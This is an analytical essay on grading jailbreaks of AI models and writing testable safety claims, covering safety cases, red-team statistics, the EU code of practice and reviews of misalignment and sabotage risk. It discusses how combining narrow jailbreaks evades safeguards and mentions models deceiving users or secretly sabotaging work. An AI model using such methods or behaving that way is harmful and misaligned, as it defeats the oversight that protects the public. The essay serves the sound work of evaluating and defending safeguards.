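Attackers can also collect narrow jailbreaks, each of which might get a low score for breadth. If each one works on a random 10% of hacking tasks, fourteen of them would together cover 77% (1 − 0.9¹⁴), which is more than the 75% that FAR.AI requires of a universal jailbreak.

The public bounty on Fable 5 took about 500 hours for each narrow jailbreak, so collecting fourteen at that rate would take about 7,000 hours. But attackers who share their discoveries can divide that work, and real jailbreaks may overlap more or less than this example assumes.

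The draft lets evaluators raise a jailbreak's level when combining it with other open findings makes it worse. To use this rule, they need to know about those findings, which different researchers may have reported to different companies or kept to themselves. A shared register would help, and the central place for receiving reports that CNAS proposes could provide one.

The rule for zero capability gain makes dangerous combinations of jailbreaks easier to miss. Each of five jailbreaks might automate a step that existing tools can already perform, and so score zero. But an attacker who used all five could run the whole attack without the expert previously needed to connect the steps. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand's summary of the draft, a technique can count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. The five jailbreaks might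 meet that test, but only if someone scores them together.

### Developments since July 2026

By November the idea had spread beyond Anthropic and its partners to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). The rating considers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. A common scale would make it harder for a company to choose criteria that suit its latest model. But the Forum's members are developers, so their proposal does not by itself provide an independent scorer.

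FAR.AI had reported no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* now describes one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore poor evidence that nobody could, and its failure to find one for Fable 5 calls for the same caution. AI Frontiers also reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks for hacking.

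On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In June it had objected when the government took a model away from the public. The two positions are compatible, because a more capable model can make the same jailbreak more dangerous. A technique that scores zero on Fable 5 could score 4 for capability gain on a successor that finds flaws no other tool can, even if the filters work as well as before.

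Anthropic cannot determine from the CJS scale when to end the pause, because the scale grades jailbreaks that someone has already found. The company needs to know how much effort it would take to find a CJS-3 or CJS-4 jailbreak in the new model, and whether the attackers it is worried about are capable of that effort.

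## Writing a safety claim that a new failure can test

Even if Anthropic measured that effort and found it high enough, it would still have to state its conclusion in a form that later jailbreaks could contradict. "Our model has strong safeguards against biological misuse" is too vague, because a critic could say the first jailbreak refutes it while the developer could still dismiss the hundredth as an exception.

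### A template for the claim

A testable claim has seven parts, filled in here for an imaginary developer:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The developer's chat service, with the safeguards it had in November 2026 |
| Harm | A universal jailbreak for biology, giving detailed and correct answers to at least 75% of a fixed list of requests |
| Attacker | A person with no training in biology, one ordinary paid account and any public tool |
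| Budget | 40 hours of work and $1,000 |
| Success probability | At most 5% |
| Date | Tested in November 2026, valid until 31 May 2027 |
| Finding that would withdraw the claim | Two or more successes in a repeat test with 60 testers, or a public jailbreak that still works a week after publication |

The vague claim then becomes: "In November 2026, a person with an ordinary account, $1,000, 40 hours and no training in biology had at most a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for biology in our chat service."

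To support the 5% figure, the developer could give 60 testers 40 hours each. If none succeeds, the rule of three puts the success rate below 3/60, or 5%. That takes 2,400 hours, somewhat more than Anthropic's paid testers spent on the final version of its classifiers. The testers also have to be at least as skilled as the attackers in the claim.

One later success would not contradict the claim, because the claim allows up to one such attacker in twenty to succeed. In a repeat test with 60 new testers, seven successes would be strong evidence against the 5% limit, since a system exactly at the limit would produce at least that many only 3% of the time. But the developer should withdraw the claim after just two successes among the 120 testers in both tests, because the true rate could then be just over 5% and the results would no longer support the claim. Under this rule, the developer will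 sometimes withdraw a correct claim, since a system with a true rate of only 1% would still fail the repeat test about 12% of the time.

A public jailbreak is different because copying it may take only minutes. Even if the jailbreak took 300 hours to find, well over the 40-hour budget, publishing it raises an attacker's chance of success from 5% to nearly 100%.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

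The claim gives an attacker's chance of finding a jailbreak but not how much harm would follow. To connect the two, a developer can write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of the term from a UK defence standard, which requires a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

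*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposes a five-step plan for testing safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) follow the plan for an imaginary AI assistant in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The steps are to specify the attacker and the harm, describe the safeguards, test them before release, test them again after release, and assemble the evidence into an argument.

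Their main claim is that the expected harm from misuse stays below a threshold T, such as a number of deaths per year. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on a project. The developer measures how much the safeguards slow them down:

1. Experts write a set of requests that represents what such a project would need.
2. Each member of a red team tries to get the requests answered. The developer plots the number of answers against the hours spent, counting an answer in full only if it is as helpful as one from the unprotected model.
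3. The developer adds time for banned accounts. The red team keeps its accounts, but each would-be ban costs it the time that a separate team needed to get around the identity checks.
4. The developer combines the plots into an estimate of E(r), the total time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests.

Suppose a novice can make use of Q answers a day. Without safeguards, r answers take r/Q days, and with safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days. If p(t) is the chance that a project succeeds after t days, then

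p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The safeguards leave the novice's chance of success after r answers unchanged but make it take longer to reach. They reduce harm only because some novices give up first. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × (average of p(t) over the times that novices are willing to spend)

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. Uplift is then R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant at all.

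Suppose novices attempt a project ten times a year. The project needs 100 answers from an AI, at 5 a day, and anyone who finishes it has a 10% chance of causing the harm. Getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, and the same project takes 150 days without AI.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 50% | 0.5 |
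| Assistant with safeguards | 80 | 5% | 0.05 |
| No assistant | 150 | 1% | 0.01 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.04 successes a year, or one every 25 years, while the unprotected assistant adds about one every two years. The developer multiplies 0.04 by D and compares the result with T. The same 60 days would hardly reduce the harm from attackers who never give up, such as government laboratories, so this safety case covers only novices.

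These figures apply only while the safeguards work. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep looking for weaknesses after release, including on social media and black markets, and commit the developer to correcting any dangerous one within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because novices need time to use the answers to cause harm. A month would be too slow if causing harm took only a few days.

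Writing the argument out as separate premises makes it possible to tell what a new failure contradicts:

| New finding | Premise it counts against |
|---|---|
| Several novices find jailbreaks faster than the red team did | Red-team members are more competent than novices on average |
| A known jailbreak still works after a month | The developer corrects dangerous weaknesses within a month |
| Attackers get useful help from requests unlike those in the test | The test requests are representative |
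| The assistant helps cause large-scale harm in a way nobody considered | The developer has identified the only dangerous pathway |

Red-teaming provides only part of the evidence. Many of the premises, including the number of attempts and how long novices persist, rest on expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A developer can choose pessimistic values throughout, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

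### A thousand attackers and one published jailbreak

A simpler example, again with invented numbers, shows how much depends on repair. Of 1,000 would-be attackers, 900 give up after 10 hours, 90 after 100 hours and 10 after 1,000 hours. The time each needs to find a jailbreak follows an exponential distribution, averaging 40 hours for a weak system and 4,000 for a strong one.

| Attackers | Hours before giving up | Succeed against the weak system | Succeed against the strong system |
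|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10 | 199 | 2.2 |
| 90 | 100 | 83 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 |
| All 1,000 | | about 292 | about 7 |

Casual attackers account for most of the successes against the weak system, but the ten most persistent attackers have about as many successes against the strong system as the 900 casual ones.

Attackers will almost certainly break both systems. They spend 28,000 hours in total, so the chance that they all fail against the strong system is e^(−28,000/4,000), or about 0.1%. A news story that someone has jailbroken the system would be true of either one.

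Now suppose one successful attacker publishes the jailbreak. If the developer never repairs it, all 1,000 can get through, however strong the system was. To see the effect of repair, suppose the attackers start at an even rate over a year, and everyone who starts while the published jailbreak works succeeds with it. For the strong system, the yearly total is then:

| Time from publication to repair | Attackers who get through |
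|---|---|
| 1 day | 9 |
| 7 days | 26 |
| 30 days | 88 |
| 90 days | 252 |

With a 30-day repair time, doubling the average break time to 8,000 hours would prevent only about 3 of the 88 successes. Cutting the repair time to a week would prevent about 62. This comparison understates the value of resistance a little, because attackers would also find fewer jailbreaks to publish in a stronger system. But a developer who reports only the 4,000 hours leaves out the repair time, which matters most once a jailbreak is public.

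Repair time includes the time it takes to notice the jailbreak, which could be months if criminals sell it privately. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case pays for reported jailbreaks and buys them on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice to buy.

Publication could also attract new attackers, which would make every figure in the table too low. The simulation of a sudden jailbreak has the same weakness because it assumes a constant number of attempts. But someone who gets past the safeguards for only a few days may not have time to finish a project that needs weeks of answers.

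### What Anthropic promised in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the aim as making models "harder to use for catastrophic harm" and protecting their weights from theft. The measures against misuse focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy requires them when a model reaches a set level of capability, or when the company has not yet established that the model is sufficiently far below that level.

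That aim is narrower than a promise that nobody will jailbreak the model or that the model will refuse to help with every crime. In a related document, Anthropic names highly effective universal jailbreaks as its main concern. A jailbreak that makes the model write insults would therefore not contradict the ASL-3 aim, and one narrow answer about chemistry would be weak evidence against it.

But "harder" is too vague to test. A safeguard makes misuse harder whether it delays an attacker by ten minutes or ten years. The hours and attempts that Anthropic later published for its classifiers partly specify the attacker's budget. Anthropic's list of blocked uses for Claude Fable 5 also identifies harms that its classifiers are not designed to prevent, so readers can tell whether a jailbreak is within scope.

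### What the EU's code of practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but following it does not conclusively prove that they do. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting call the code voluntary and say they expected the obligations it covers to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

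A company that signs the code commits to:

- define levels of risk, justify where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and describe the safeguards that each level requires;
- carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and add safeguards and reassess if the risk is unacceptable;
- keep assessing the model after release, taking serious incidents into account;
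- review its whole approach every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the approach is no longer adequate, for example because safeguards have become materially less effective.

The company must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks before release, according to a summary by the law firm BCLP.

Companies choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The think tank CSET considers it critical that they do so in advance, because they then cannot relax the standard when a release is at stake. A threat model gives the same protection when the developer writes it before the test. Setting the standard early doesn't stop a company from choosing a lax one, although the company has to justify its choice.

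The code also requires its levels of risk to be measurable and based on what the model can do. A new jailbreak does not change what a model can do, so it matters under the code mainly as evidence that the safeguards have become less effective. A company with a claim like the one in the template could tell when that had happened, while a company that had promised only "strong safeguards" would have to argue over whether it had after every report.

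### Claims that rest on what a model cannot do

Some models are safe to release because they are not capable enough to cause the harm in question, even without safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls an argument that a model is safe for this reason an *inability safety case*. It calls an argument that relies on safeguards a *control safety case*. A jailbreak undermines an inability case only if it gets the model to do something the developer had said it couldn't do.

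Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on both kinds of argument. One section covers *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Its numbered claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that any harm they attempted would probably be mitigated. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities. They gave much less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

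The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions.

The reason for agreeing determines which new findings matter. Another case of a model deceiving its user would not undermine METR's conclusion much, because METR was not relying on the models to behave well. A model that secretly carried out long and difficult sabotage would undermine it, even if it did so only once in a controlled test.

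It is also hard to show that a model cannot do something. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities, because the tasks were not hard enough. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. When an evaluator runs out of hard tasks, or a red team runs out of attacks, the result may reflect the limits of the test.

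The margin may already be small. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

The wording of such claims can also make them hard to test. Anthropic's report calls different dangers "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", and readers may disagree about what evidence would contradict each label. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She thinks it is premature to ask outsiders to check these claims, and that companies and independent investigators should first publish much more of the underlying evidence. A template cannot supply that evidence,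 but an empty row for success probability would at least show readers that it is missing.

### When one success could be catastrophic

If a single jailbreak could lead to millions of deaths, a claim that only 7 attackers in 1,000 will succeed is alarming. Some people conclude that no claim with a budget and a success probability is good enough for such harms.

The numbers in the earlier example support part of this view. The average break time would have to be about 2.8 million hours for there to be a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 attackers succeeds. By the rule of three, red-teamers would have to work about 8.4 million hours without a success to show this. That would take more than 4,000 people working full-time for a year, so no developer could establish such a claim by red-teaming alone.

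The usual reply is that every safety-critical industry works with bounded claims. The defence standard's definition is also bounded, because it concerns whether a system is safe in a particular use and environment. Language model developers have no stronger alternative, because they cannot show that no jailbreak exists.

The reply is right about the form of the claim, but the evidence for a particular claim may still not be good enough. A catastrophe usually takes more than a jailbreak, since the attacker may also need materials, equipment, practical skill and enough time to work without being caught. If one jailbreak in 10,000 led to a catastrophe, 7 jailbreaks a year would mean a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,400. Governments and the public could then debate whether that risk was acceptable. But that one-in-10,000 figure would have to come from experts on weapons and crime, and if they had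 underestimated it by a factor of 100, the yearly risk would be about 7%.

For some harms, nobody can yet defend such a figure. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about harms that happen too fast for a repair to help. Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI, even over a few months, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become much more capable. A developer that cannot defend a figure should say so rather than fill in the template with a guess. It can still restrict the model to vetted users or delay its release without knowing how long a jailbreak takes to find.

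### When a claim expires

A developer can use the size of a claim's margin to set its expiry date. In the earlier example, attackers can spend $5,000 and the cheapest known attack costs $14,200. If the cost of attacks halves every six months, the cheapest one will come within their budget after about nine months. If the cost halves every three months, it will do so after about four and a half months.

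Some events should end a claim before its expiry date. For a claim about safeguards, these include a new kind of attack, a change to the safeguards, or publication of the model's weights. UK AISI's account of its testing mentions two outside developments that can matter: new software for running models as agents and new ways around safeguards. An inability claim can also end when users give the same model better tools, and it does not automatically apply to a more capable successor.

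Developers can say which later models a claim covers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, and that the same assessment applied to future models within a specified scope. With such a scope, developers don't have to write a new safety case for every minor update, but a developer under pressure to release may be tempted to classify a major update as minor.

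Outside review can take up much of the time a safety claim remains useful. The August 2026 report covered models as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, 14 weeks after that date. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A claim that rests on limited capability may therefore need to expire sooner, even as it takes longer to check.

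An expired claim may still be true, but the developer can no longer use it to justify keeping the model available. So before release, the developer should decide what to do if the claim expires or has to be withdrawn because of a new finding. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer first tries to improve the safeguards and, if the estimated risk stays too high, restricts access to the assistant before the month is over.
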